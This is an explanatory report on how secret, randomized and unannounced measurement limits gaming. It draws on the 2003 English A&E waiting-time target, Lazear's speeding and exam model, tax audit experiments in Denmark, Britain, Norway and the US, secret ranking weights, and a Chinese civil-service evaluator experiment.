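# Secret, randomized and unannounced measurement as protection against gaming

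## Hidden measurement and the argument that it prevents gaming

A measurement is hidden if those being measured do not know its timing, items, grading criteria or grader in advance. Tax authorities, schools, hospital inspectors, financial auditors and the owners of AI benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compare their models) all use some form of hidden measurement, mostly to prevent gaming, which means raising a measured result without the improvement it should reflect. In this report, the evaluator is whoever measures and attaches consequences to the result, and the measured party is whoever the evaluator judges, such as a taxpayer, hospital, firm, AI developer or AI model.

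A well-documented case of gaming occurred in England in March 2003. The government wanted accident and emergency (A&E) departments to deal with 90 per cent of patients within four hours, and it warned hospitals that it would measure them for one week from 24 March. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, surveyed 95 A&E consultants. *Hospitals hit waiting target* (Laurance, 2003) reported that 55 per cent of the departments met the target in the week before, 85 per cent during the monitored week, and 63 per cent in the week after. *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) reported that, of the first 100 consultants to reply, 56 per cent said their departments had brought in temporary agency staff, 25 per cent mentioned double or extended shifts, and 14 per cent said that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery to free beds.

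The survey left out more than half of the country's departments, and the doctors who answered may have disliked the target to begin with. The health minister David Lammy complained in Parliament that the BMA had asked only 30 per cent of its members, and said that performance had improved every month since September and went on improving in April (Hansard, 2003). For *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, Munro, Mason and Nicholl wrote to every emergency department in England, and 35 of the 111 that replied had changed nothing for the week. The target also seems to have done a good deal of good over the longer run. The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) puts the share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E at 23 per cent in 2002 and 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Doctors did see patients faster during the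 monitored week, but the hospitals that gamed the measurement made that week unrepresentative of the other fifty-one.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a hospital's performance in an ordinary week in March is a fair guide to the rest of its year, until the government announces that it will reward or punish the hospital for that week.

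Goodhart's law covers several failures, and secrecy helps with only one of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional case, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall, mediocre players, because height and skill are only partly correlated. In the extremal case, a coach who looks for the tallest people alive may go beyond the range in which height helps. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) illustrates the causal case with a classroom where pupils in the front row tend to get better marks. A teacher who moves the weakest pupils there will probably not raise their marks. Nobody in these examples is trying to beat the measure, so hiding it would change nothing. Secrecy is relevant to the adversarial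 case, where the measured party knows the measure and responds to it.

### What an evaluator can hide

A year after the monitoring week, Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, proposed more randomness as a way to limit gaming in the NHS, England's public health service. Gwyn Bevan knew the system from inside, having run the office for performance information at the commission that rated hospitals. Their short article already mentions all four of the things that an evaluator can hide:

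- The timing: inspectors arrive without notice.
- The items: students sit an examination without having seen the questions.
- The grading criteria: in the first two years of the NHS's published ratings, managers knew the government's priorities and key targets but not exactly how the ratings would reflect them.
- The grader: a hospital manager cannot find out beforehand who will assess the hospital.

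*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument for hidden measurement to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their examination would cover, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". The core of the argument is still that if the questions may come from anywhere, the safest preparation is to learn the whole subject. Bevan and Hood apply the same reasoning to the (probably apocryphal) Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because planners had set its target in tonnes. A risk-averse manager who does not know whether the planners will weigh the nails or count them has a reason to make nails of a sensible size.

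In Manheim's general version of the idea, an evaluator can keep a metric secret, choose part of it after the measured party has finished the work, or set the weights at random. Each option has drawbacks. Manheim warns that secrecy can look unfair and erode trust, and Ederer and colleagues point out that risk-averse people will want higher pay to work under a rule they cannot see. Bevan and Hood also concede that an announced inspection is useful because it makes an organisation examine itself carefully.

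### Standing secrets and fresh random draws

Some hidden facts stay hidden much better than others. A standing secret is a fixed fact, such as a set of test questions or a grading formula, that someone can learn once and exploit for as long as the evaluator uses it. A fresh random draw is made anew for each check, so knowing all the past draws does not reveal the next one.

Suppose an audit office chooses which towns to visit by lottery. Every year an official publicly draws 50 names from an urn containing 1,000, then puts them all back. A mayor can read the rules, attend the draw and keep a complete list of earlier audits, but the town's chance of an audit next year is still 5 per cent. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses lotteries to answer the complaint that randomness conflicts with transparency, by pointing out that players may know everything about how a lottery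 works and still not know which numbers will come up. Once the draw has taken place, the selected towns know they will be audited, so the auditors need to arrive soon afterwards.

An exam that a school district reuses every year may work well in its first year. But pupils remember some of the questions and teachers have seen the paper, so lessons can drift towards what came up last time without anyone stealing a copy. Scores then keep rising while becoming a worse measure of what pupils know. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) looked for this effect by giving pupils in one large school district an unfamiliar test of the same material. Their results on that test suggested they knew much less reading and mathematics than their scores on the district's routine test had implied. The routine test presumably still measured some of what they knew,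 but a good part of what it measured was familiarity with the test.

An exam with new questions every year falls somewhere between the reused exam and the lottery. Students cannot find this year's questions in last year's paper, but they can learn what kind of question the examiners like, and Manheim notes that this knowledge alone can give a student an unfair advantage. Each new paper reveals a little more about the examiners' habits. Past draws of the town lottery do not help anyone predict the next one, because the odds are equal and public. If the audit office quietly favoured towns with large road budgets, towns could gradually work that out from the list of past audits. A useful test for any scheme is whether the next check would still surprise a measured party that knew the whole procedure and every past result.

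### The four premises

The claim that hidden measurement prevents gaming needs four things to be true at once:

1. Stakes: at the actual odds of a check, real work pays better than gaming.
2. Surprise: the measured party cannot predict the check or recognise it under way.
3. Retention: scores, insiders and other measured parties do not give away what the evaluator has hidden.
4. Reach: the checks cover what matters, so gaming cannot simply move elsewhere.

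Some invented figures for the A&E week show how Stakes can fail. Suppose the extra staff needed to meet the target cost a hospital £20,000 a week. If the government announces the week, the hospital can pass by spending £20,000. If the government picks the week at random and keeps it secret, one week of extra staff has only a 1 in 52 chance of being the right week, and a hospital that wants to be sure of passing must pay £1.04 million to staff the whole year. If failing would cost the hospital more than that, the manager hires the staff and patients get shorter waits all year. Otherwise, the manager hires nobody and accepts the bad mark. A driver on a patrolled road similarly weighs the fine against the odds of meeting a patrol.

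Even in the failed case, the evaluator gains something, because the bad mark is accurate. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) observes that secrecy can be useful when the aim is to measure people rather than to motivate them. To be motivated, people must also understand the goal. Students who do not know the subject of a test have no reason to study for it. Similarly, Bevan and Hood note that managers may become fatalistic and treat their ratings as a lottery if what is assessed becomes too unpredictable.

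When Surprise fails, the measured party does the real work only while the evaluator is looking, as the hospitals did in March 2003. An unpredictable date is not enough to prevent this, because someone who can recognise a check once it has begun can still change behaviour in time. Bevan and Hood's 2006 study of NHS targets gives the example of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and appeared able to stop whenever he had good reason to fear suspicion. A statistical method applied to the historical records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him at the time if he had known the threshold, since he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. They suggest adding face-to-face scrutiny and random visits to the statistics.

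Secrecy tends to degrade over time, in Manheim's account, because people see who gets rewarded and work out what the evaluator must have measured. Insiders can reveal the secret sooner, and managers or regulators whose own standing depends on good results have a motive to do so. Such leaks probably do happen, since US law penalizes them in the case of nursing homes. All standard government surveys of these homes must be unannounced, and anyone who tells a home when its survey will take place risks a penalty of up to $2,000, according to the website Health Information & the Law. The regulation, which appears in FindLaw's *Basis for civil money penalties*, also covers people who cause someone else to pass on the date.

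A leaked inspection date compromises only one visit, because the next date is random, but a leaked grading formula compromises every assessment until the evaluator replaces it. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as examiners do when they write new tests each year. Scores can also leak information about a holdout set, which is a set of test items that the evaluator keeps back and uses only for scoring. A developer who tries many versions of an AI model against the set learns a little about the items from every score.

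Unpredictable measurement can still fail to prevent gaming if it doesn't cover all the work that matters. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes eye clinics in Bristol that had a target for the waiting times of new outpatients but none for follow-up appointments. The clinics met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and by one estimate at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Measuring at random times would not have helped those patients, because nobody was measuring follow-ups at all.

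The chairman of the BMA's A&E committee had suggested a simpler remedy than keeping the monitoring week secret. Most departments already sent weekly figures to the Department of Health, so the government could use those all year round, and there would be no special week to prepare for. But hospitals could still make patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, or put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds. Bevan and Hood record both practices. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported this. Real improvement and gaming can also occur together. At one hospital in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, a study based partly on staff interviews, senior clinicians reorganised the whole hospital to shorten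 emergency waits, but staff also described patients "falling off the screen" when someone stopped the clock early.

Secrecy can sometimes lead a developer to improve a model on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and an AI developer who knows others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to train a model for anything off the list. If the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn at random from a hidden list, the developer's best response is to raise the model's average score over every task that, as far as the developer knows, might be on the list, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

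Truong and colleagues prove that society then loses at most 4 × B × D compared with the best model the developer could have built. B is the largest possible gap between two models on any one task. D is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the developer's guess about the test and the real importance of the tasks. If a developer knows everything that matters and assumes the evaluator does too, D is zero and the developer trains for all of it.

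This extra reach depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. With repeated testing, the developer learns which tasks never come up and can stop working on them. In the model, the evaluator can regain this reach only by continuing to find missing tasks and add them to the list.

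## Random checks with known odds

Drivers, taxpayers and students face the same choice as a hospital manager who doesn't know which week the government will monitor. The economist Edward Lazear modelled this choice in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004). In his model, secrecy sometimes makes people behave worse than they would if they knew exactly where the checks were.

Suppose a road is Z miles long and has G police patrols. Each patrol watches one mile and catches everyone who speeds there. A driver gains V, in saved time or enjoyment, from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K for speeding past a patrol.

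If the police place their patrols at random and keep the positions secret, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding on that mile is K × G/Z. The driver speeds if this is less than V. Because the expected fine is the same on every mile, secret patrols either stop the driver from speeding everywhere or have no effect at all.

If the police announce the positions, a speeding driver is certain to be fined on G miles and can't be fined on the rest. As long as K is greater than V, the driver slows down only on those G miles.

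Drivers change their minds when KG/Z equals V, which happens at VZ/K secret patrols. On a 100-mile road with a $200 fine and a gain of $10 a mile, that is five patrols.

| Patrols | Expected fine per mile if secret | Miles without speeding if secret | Miles without speeding if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | $12 | 100 | 6 |

Two extra patrols protect two more miles if the police announce them, and a hundred more if they don't.

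In Lazear's fuller version of the model, the police can also name a stretch of road and hide the patrols somewhere within it. The California Highway Patrol did this on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. In the example above, hiding four patrols in a named stretch of 79 miles produces an expected fine of $10.13 a mile, which is just enough to stop speeding on all 79 miles, rather than on four or none. An evaluator with too few checks to cover everything may therefore do best to announce a limited area and keep the exact checks within it secret.

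However, the police would need to know V quite precisely, since naming 81 miles instead of 79 would protect nothing. Real drivers differ in how much they enjoy speeding, so in practice protection would fall more gradually.

### Exams and tax returns

Lazear treats a syllabus as the road and the exam questions as the patrols. V becomes the effort of learning one item, and K the loss from being unable to answer a question about it, such as a worse chance of getting into a good college. If an exam has m questions drawn at random from n items, a student learns everything when V is below K × m/n and nothing when V is above it. Lazear argues that candidates who find studying hard may give up when they could be asked about anything, and would learn more if the examiner told them the questions. Bentham expected the same uncertainty to make candidates study everything.

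In one of Lazear's examples, students face a ten-question test on 100 items. The effort of learning an item varies between 0 and 1, and the penalty for missing a question is 0.5. If most items are hard to learn, Lazear's assumptions imply that students learn 2.5 items on average when they know the questions and only 0.25 when they don't. If most items are easy, they learn 7.5 items when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't. Secrecy therefore works better for people who learn easily. Lazear thinks this is why teachers give young children the exact list of words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may be told only the general subject area of an exam.

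Tax returns are more complicated because a tax authority wants to collect money as well as deter cheating. Suppose a return has 100 items with $10 of tax due on each, the penalty for cheating on an item is $200 (including the unpaid tax), and the authority can check four items. If it announces which four, the taxpayer pays the $40 due on them and cheats on the rest. If it keeps them secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything, gets caught four times and pays $800. Secrecy deters less cheating in this case but collects twenty times as much money. With six secret checks, the taxpayer would be honest on every item and pay the full $1,000.

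An evaluator who can't afford more checks could raise the penalty. Doubling the speeding fine to $400 would halve the number of secret patrols needed, from 5 to 2.5. But Lazear points out that higher stakes also increase the incentive to find out what the evaluator is checking. A driver facing a $20 fine probably won't bother to learn where the police park, while one who could lose a licence might pay for an app that shows it. Higher stakes therefore help satisfy the Stakes premise but make Surprise and Retention harder to satisfy.

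The model also assumes that everyone knows the odds. The standard economic model of tax evasion makes the same assumption, so in that model a taxpayer learns nothing new about the audit rate from being audited, and an audit shouldn't change what they report the following year. Tax authorities have since tested this prediction on taxpayers.

### The Danish experiment

The largest test of stated odds took place in Denmark. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax agency on a sample of 25,020 employees and 17,764 self-employed people. The agency chose half of them at random and audited every item on the returns they filed in 2007, without warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards that they were part of a study. It did not audit the other half, even if their returns looked suspicious. The audits took up 21 per cent of the agency's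 audit resources that year.

In 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, the agency sent letters to some employees from both halves. It told a third of the employees that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The rest got no letter. The agency left the self-employed out of this stage because it could not manage their inclusion administratively.

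The 2007 audits found that people had failed to report about 1.8 per cent of their net income. Most Danish income reaches the agency through a third party, such as an employer or a bank, and the agency compares those reports with the tax return. People evaded tax on only 0.3 per cent of this income, but on 37 per cent of the income that only they reported. Self-reported income made up 5 per cent of the total and accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion.

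The 37 per cent figure makes evasion look large because self-reported gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving a small net amount to compare it with. The difference is still very large if one counts only positive income, with rates of 15.8 per cent for self-reported income and 0.2 per cent for the rest. Auditors also miss some evasion, probably mostly in self-reported income.

Self-employed Danes misreported 0.9 per cent of the business income that a third party had also reported, compared with 11.6 per cent of the business income that they alone reported. This suggests that the chance of detection mattered more than any difference in honesty between people who choose self-employment and people who choose a salary, although Kleven and colleagues did not assign third-party reporting at random.

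In Lazear's terms, third-party reporting is like an announced patrol on 95 per cent of the road. Danes knew that the agency would check their wages, and they reported them almost perfectly. The most effective check in the Danish system was therefore an announced one, and hidden checks had to deal with the remaining 5 per cent.

On that remainder, people were more honest than Lazear's model would predict. The agency audits about 4.2 per cent of individual returns in a normal year. If it chose them at random and always found the evasion, the penalty would have to be about 24 times the unpaid tax to make cheating a bad bet, and Danish auditors rarely impose any fine. Kleven and colleagues explain part of the gap by letting the chance of detection rise as a person hides more. In their model, a taxpayer stops hiding income at the point where

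p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1.

Here p is the chance of detection, θ is the fine as a fraction of the unpaid tax, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when the hidden amount rises by 1 per cent. If someone has already hidden all their cash income and starts to hide wages as well, p rises sharply, so it can make sense to stop before hiding wages even if there is no fine.

The year after the audits, people in the audited group raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than people in the unaudited group did. This difference was 45 per cent of the amount the audits had uncovered, and about nine-tenths of it was self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues think the audits led people to see detection as more likely.

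The letters are the most direct evidence for the Stakes premise. Among employees who got no letter, 13.4 per cent changed the pre-filled return the agency had sent them. A letter raised this by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all of the extra changes increased the person's taxable income. The letter that promised a certain audit had about twice the effect of the one that gave even odds, so people were responding to the odds as well as to any general pressure that a letter from the tax agency might create.

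The letters had less effect on people who had just been audited, perhaps because they already thought detection was likely. The experiment doesn't establish how many audits are enough, because the stated odds of 50 and 100 per cent are far above any normal audit rate and most employees have little income to hide. But it does show that people respond to stated odds in the predicted direction.

### How long the effect of an audit lasts

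Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 people whom Britain's tax authority, HMRC, selected at random for audit between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09. HMRC lacked the staff to audit about a third of them. The audits' effect on reported tax peaked two years after the audited year, remained statistically significant for five years and had almost disappeared by the eighth. Over the first five years, the average audit brought in an extra £1,230 through changed behaviour, about one and a half times what the audit itself recovered.

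The effect faded at different speeds for different kinds of income. Six years after the peak, people were still reporting about 80 per cent of the extra pension income, while the effect on self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared after three. Advani and colleagues argue that fear of another audit would have faded at the same rate for every kind. They attribute the difference to what HMRC learns from an audit about a person's real income. A pension hardly changes from year to year, so a sudden fall would look suspicious, but a plumber's profits can fall for many honest reasons. The separate estimates are noisy, but among people who had both kinds of income, the effect also faded faster for the less stable source in eight of ten comparisons.

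*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in American data. Random audits raised later tax payments, but the effect was brief for income that no third party reported. People with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less initially.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the rules rather than from fear. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied random audits of one easily misunderstood deduction in Norway. People whose claims the auditors rejected claimed 12 per cent less the next year and 5 per cent less in the fifth year, although fewer than 1 per cent of those audited received a penalty. People whose claims the auditors accepted didn't change their behaviour. Hebous and colleagues think many of the first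 group had learned the rules. A fall in wrong claims after an audit is therefore weaker evidence for the Stakes premise than the response to the Danish letters.

An audit can also make people less honest if they think a second one is unlikely. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a bomb was unlikely to hit the same place again. Students in laboratory experiments have behaved this way, but Advani and colleagues found no sign of the effect among British taxpayers.

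The evidence from the United States is more mixed. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared self-employed Americans who had been audited with similar people who had not. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had chosen the audited people because they looked risky, so the comparison relies on statistical matching. After a face-to-face audit that began before the next return was due, people reported on average 42 per cent more tax over two years. After a postal audit with the same timing, they reported 3 per cent less in the first year and 6 per cent less in the second. Postal audits that began later had a positive effect, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Postal audits cost $564 on average, against $6,418 for a face-to-face audit, and by 2023 they made up about 85 per cent of individual audits.

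Companies seem to respond more strategically. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that US corporations grew more aggressive about avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, then became sharply less aggressive, which is consistent with revising their estimate of the risk. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013) reported preliminary results that audited companies went about 3.9 years between audits and could apparently predict the next one to some extent.

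Relaxing after an audit is a mistake if the authority chooses whom to audit by a lottery like the one used to audit towns. But if it really does leave companies alone for several years after an audit, they are right to relax, and they can exploit the predictable schedule, as some inspected organisations do.

### Random selection and secret formulas

Most tax authorities choose few of their audits at random. Between 1999 and 2009, a British taxpayer who filed a return had a 0.04 per cent chance of a random audit each year and a 2.8 per cent chance of a targeted one, according to Advani and colleagues. The tax authority, HMRC, uses random audits partly to ensure that nobody's risk is zero. But at odds of 1 in 2,500, random audits alone would deter people only if the penalty were 2,500 times the unpaid tax. At this rate, they are useful mainly for the information they provide.

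Targeting audits makes sense because some people evade far more tax than others. The British random audits found that 36 per cent of people had underpaid, but most of those owed £1,000 or less. The 4 per cent of underpayers who owed more than £10,000 accounted for over 42 per cent of the unpaid tax. An authority that can guess who these large underpayers are will recover far more from each audit.

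Norway provides an unusually clean comparison of the two methods. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tax authority randomly selected 15,000 people for an audit from about 310,000 who had claimed large deductions. The authority then trained a machine-learning model on the results, using about 50 facts about each person, to predict who had made a false claim. The random audits led to corrections for about 20 per cent of the people audited, but for only 5 per cent of those with the lowest risk scores from the model and more than 40 per cent of those with the highest.

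For the 2014 tax year, the authority audited everyone the model scored above a secret threshold, about 6,500 people. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the threshold with people just below it. Those above claimed about 21,000 kroner less in deductions over the next three years. The random audits had reduced later claims by an average of only 6,700 kroner over four years, largely because they included many people who had done nothing wrong.

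A secret formula carries a risk that a lottery does not, because it stays in use and someone might work it out. That person could then cheat in a way that kept their score low and face almost no chance of an audit. Løyland and colleagues consider this practically impossible in Norway, because the score combines so many facts and the threshold depends on how many audits the authority can carry out. They found no sign that people had arranged their returns to fall just below the threshold, but the model was new at the time, so nobody had had long to study it. A tax preparer who sees hundreds of clients' returns would also have a better chance of working out the formula than a single taxpayer.

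The IRS has used a secret formula for much longer. Its Discriminant Function, or DIF, scores each return by how likely an audit is to find something. In the 2016 fiscal year, IRS revenue agents closed 25,834 audits of individuals that the DIF had selected and 16,904 from the agency's random research programme, according to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The report found that the highest-scoring returns often did not produce the largest tax bills. The IRS disagreed that this revealed anything useful about the formula and said its research data supported the model.

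That research data has to come from random audits. Suppose a formula flags large travel expenses but not home-office expenses. If the IRS audited only flagged returns, it would collect more and more evidence about travel and almost none about home offices. People could start inventing home offices, and the audits would not produce the data needed to correct the formula. A random sample includes returns that the formula doesn't flag, so it can reveal the formula's mistakes. TIGTA confirms that the IRS uses results from its random programme to update the DIF.

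The formula becomes outdated without new samples. GAO's *Tax Administration*, published in 2003 by the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the IRS was still relying on compliance data from the late 1980s. The IRS was then reviewing about 47,000 randomly selected returns for the 2001 tax year to replace those data.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS has since cut the sample from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for most years since 2017. For comparison, the IRS closed roughly 626,000 audits of individuals in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. To get more from the smaller sample, the IRS now uses AI models to help choose it. For the 2021 tax year, the models picked out 2,500 returns whose filers seemed likely to owe a lot. They also grouped returns by how much the IRS might learn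 from them about new kinds of evasion, and the agency then drew 1,500 at random from those groups. Every return still had some chance of selection in that draw, so the sample was not limited to returns the models had flagged as suspicious.

Even a perfectly random sample can only train a formula to find evasion that the auditors recognise. The IRS tries to correct for what they miss, and GAO reports that this raises the IRS's estimate of tax lost each year through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Some of the missed evasion is among the richest taxpayers, who can afford to hide income where an ordinary audit won't find it. Their chance of being caught may be much lower than their chance of being audited, and Lazear's inequality has to hold for the chance of being caught.

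## Keeping the grading criteria undisclosed

The magazine *U.S. News* publishes the formula it uses to rank American law schools. In 2013 the formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to a school's reputation, 25 per cent to its selectivity, 20 per cent to its graduates' success in finding jobs and 15 per cent to its resources. Ederer and colleagues recount that some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. A lottery like the one for tax audits wouldn't help, because the magazine measures every school. But it could hide how it weighs the results, and in 2010 it said it intended to become less open about its methods.

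### Two tasks and a coin toss

Ederer and colleagues use a two-task model to work out when hiding the weights is worthwhile. Suppose a school pays a teacher a bonus for pupils' progress in reading and arithmetic, and a point of progress takes 25 per cent more effort in one subject than in the other. The head wants progress in both subjects but, unlike the teacher, doesn't know which is harder to teach.

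Achieving a points of progress in the easier subject and b points in the harder one costs the teacher ½(a + 1.25b)² in effort, measured in hundreds of pounds, so each extra point costs more than the last. If the school announces that it will pay £400 a point in either subject, the teacher works only on the easier one and stops at four points, because further progress would cost more than it earns.

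A head who knew which subject a teacher found harder could pay 25 per cent more for it, and the teacher would then be willing to work on both. If the head doesn't know, letting the teacher choose between two contracts doesn't help, because a teacher who finds reading easy will pick the contract that pays extra for reading. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published schemes with fixed rates per point can get both kinds of teacher to work on both subjects, however small the difference in difficulty.

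Now suppose the head promises to toss a coin at the end of the year and pay £900 a point for the winning subject and nothing for the other. A teacher who has worked only on reading will get either a large bonus or none. A risk-averse teacher would give up some of the average bonus to avoid that gamble, and can do so by working on both subjects. If λ is the relative difficulty of the harder subject (1.25), β is the pay per point (9, in hundreds of pounds) and r is the teacher's risk aversion, a teacher who works on both will choose a and b so that

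a + λb = β / (1 + λ)

r × β × (a − b) = ln λ.

The first equation determines the total effort, and the second determines the gap between the subjects. The gap shrinks as the teacher becomes more cautious or the stakes rise.

| Scheme and teacher | Progress in easier subject | Progress in harder subject |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate of £400 for both | 4 | 0 |
| Coin toss, very cautious teacher (r = 0.1) | 1.92 | 1.67 |
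| Coin toss, slightly cautious teacher (r = 0.01) | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| Coin toss, teacher indifferent to risk (r = 0) | 4.5 | 0 |

The very cautious teacher produces 3.58 points in total, compared with 4 under the published scheme. Hiding the criterion has made things worse if the head only cares about the total, but if pupils need both subjects, 1.67 points in the neglected one may easily be worth the lower total.

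The school also has to pay for the risk. Suppose luck shifts the result in each subject independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The very cautious teacher would want about £160 to accept the risk under the published scheme and about £411 under the coin toss. Only £6 of the £411 is for the coin toss, because the teacher hedges against it by working almost equally on both subjects. The rest compensates for having the whole bonus depend on one noisy test at a high rate, whereas the published scheme spreads it over two. Secrecy is therefore cheaper when the measurements are accurate.

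In the general model, the evaluator can also pay something for the losing task, which reduces the risk but weakens the pressure to balance. With the best choice of weights, hiding them beats every published scheme of this simple kind if the evaluator values balance enough and one of three further conditions holds:

- The measured party only slightly prefers one task to the other.
- The measured party is very risk-averse and the measurements are accurate.
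- Luck plays little part, or affects both tasks in the same way, so that averaging two results wouldn't remove much of it.

Publishing the criteria works better than keeping them secret if the evaluator already knows which task the measured party finds easier, if the measured party isn't cautious enough to hedge, or if the evaluator doesn't care much about balance between tasks. Bentham's argument for unseen examinations therefore depends on candidates who dislike risk. Keeping the criteria secret can help even when the evaluator is able to measure everything, whereas the police in Lazear's example had too few patrols to cover the road.

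The restriction to fixed rates per point matters a great deal. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the evaluator could use any pay rule, some published rule would give the measured party the same incentives as the coin toss for less money. They exclude such rules because the rules can be complicated to describe and hard to understand. That is a fair reason for a job with a dozen parts, but a school with two subjects could announce that the bonus will depend on whichever subject has the worse results.

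### Hiding the grader in the Chinese civil service

China hires more than 30,000 graduates a year to work as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships on two-year contracts. Most of them want a permanent post afterwards. Each graduate has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assign work. Only one supervisor writes the evaluation that counts towards a permanent post, and the graduate normally knows which one from the start. Some graduates reportedly make tea for that supervisor or pick up the supervisor's children from school.

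De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested what happens when graduates don't know which supervisor will evaluate them. They worked with two provincial governments and all 3,785 graduates those governments employed under the programme, in 788 townships. In September 2017 they told two-thirds of the graduates which supervisor had been randomly chosen to evaluate them. They told the other third that the evaluator would be chosen at random at the end of the cycle. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group.

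In June 2018 the researchers surveyed each graduate's supervisors and up to five colleagues. By then they had lost about a quarter of the sample, mostly because a graduate or supervisor had moved to another post, which left 2,854 graduates. The losses were about equally common in the two groups.

A random draw decided which of a graduate's two supervisors would evaluate them. When graduates knew who had been picked, that supervisor scored them 0.22 points higher than the other did, on a scale from 1 to 7, according to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the same researchers. When graduates didn't know, the gap was 0.02 points. Since the draw was random, the larger gap probably came from what graduates did to please their evaluator. This included real work, as graduates who knew their evaluator put more effort into the tasks that supervisor had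 assigned.

Colleagues gave an average score of 5.34 to graduates who didn't know their evaluator and 5.12 to those who did. De Janvry et al. compare this difference to the one between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The supervisor who wasn't the evaluator also scored graduates 0.215 points higher when they didn't know who the evaluator was, while the evaluator's own scores barely changed. Evaluators apparently lost some special attention from graduates but gained about as much from better work overall.

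Colleagues' opinions are a reasonable measure here because they didn't count towards promotion, and most graduates didn't expect anyone to ask for them. But they are still opinions, and colleagues were generous, judging that 87 per cent of the graduates deserved a permanent post. Pay is a more objective check, since some posts give bonuses for work such as overtime. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator earned about 49 yuan a month more, or 2.3 per cent. Among the 193 nurses, the difference was about 116 yuan, equivalent to almost six extra night shifts a month, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few nurses.

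This explanation holds even if the graduates are not risk-averse. If two supervisors are equally likely to write the evaluation, an hour spent pleasing only one of them is worth, on average, half as much as when that supervisor was certain to write it. An hour spent on work that both supervisors appreciate, such as helping villagers to claim benefits, is worth as much as before. The teacher in the two-subject example had no such option, because every hour went to one subject or the other. Hiding the criteria is therefore more likely to work if some useful activity counts under every rule the evaluator might apply.

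### When secrecy makes the evaluator less accurate

The Chinese graduates knew both supervisors and could see what each of them wanted. Loan applicants often know much less about how the bank will judge them. Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as "approve" and "deny", and applicants change their details to get into the group they want. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a bank that hides its classifier can make more mistakes than one that publishes it.

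Suppose a bank scores applicants out of 100. Those whose honest score is at least 50 would repay the loan, and anyone can add up to 10 points through cosmetic changes, such as holding several credit cards. The bank expects this, so it publishes a pass mark of 60. Everyone with an honest score from 50 to 60 tops it up to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody below 50 can reach the mark. The bank makes no mistakes, but many good borrowers waste some effort on cosmetic changes.

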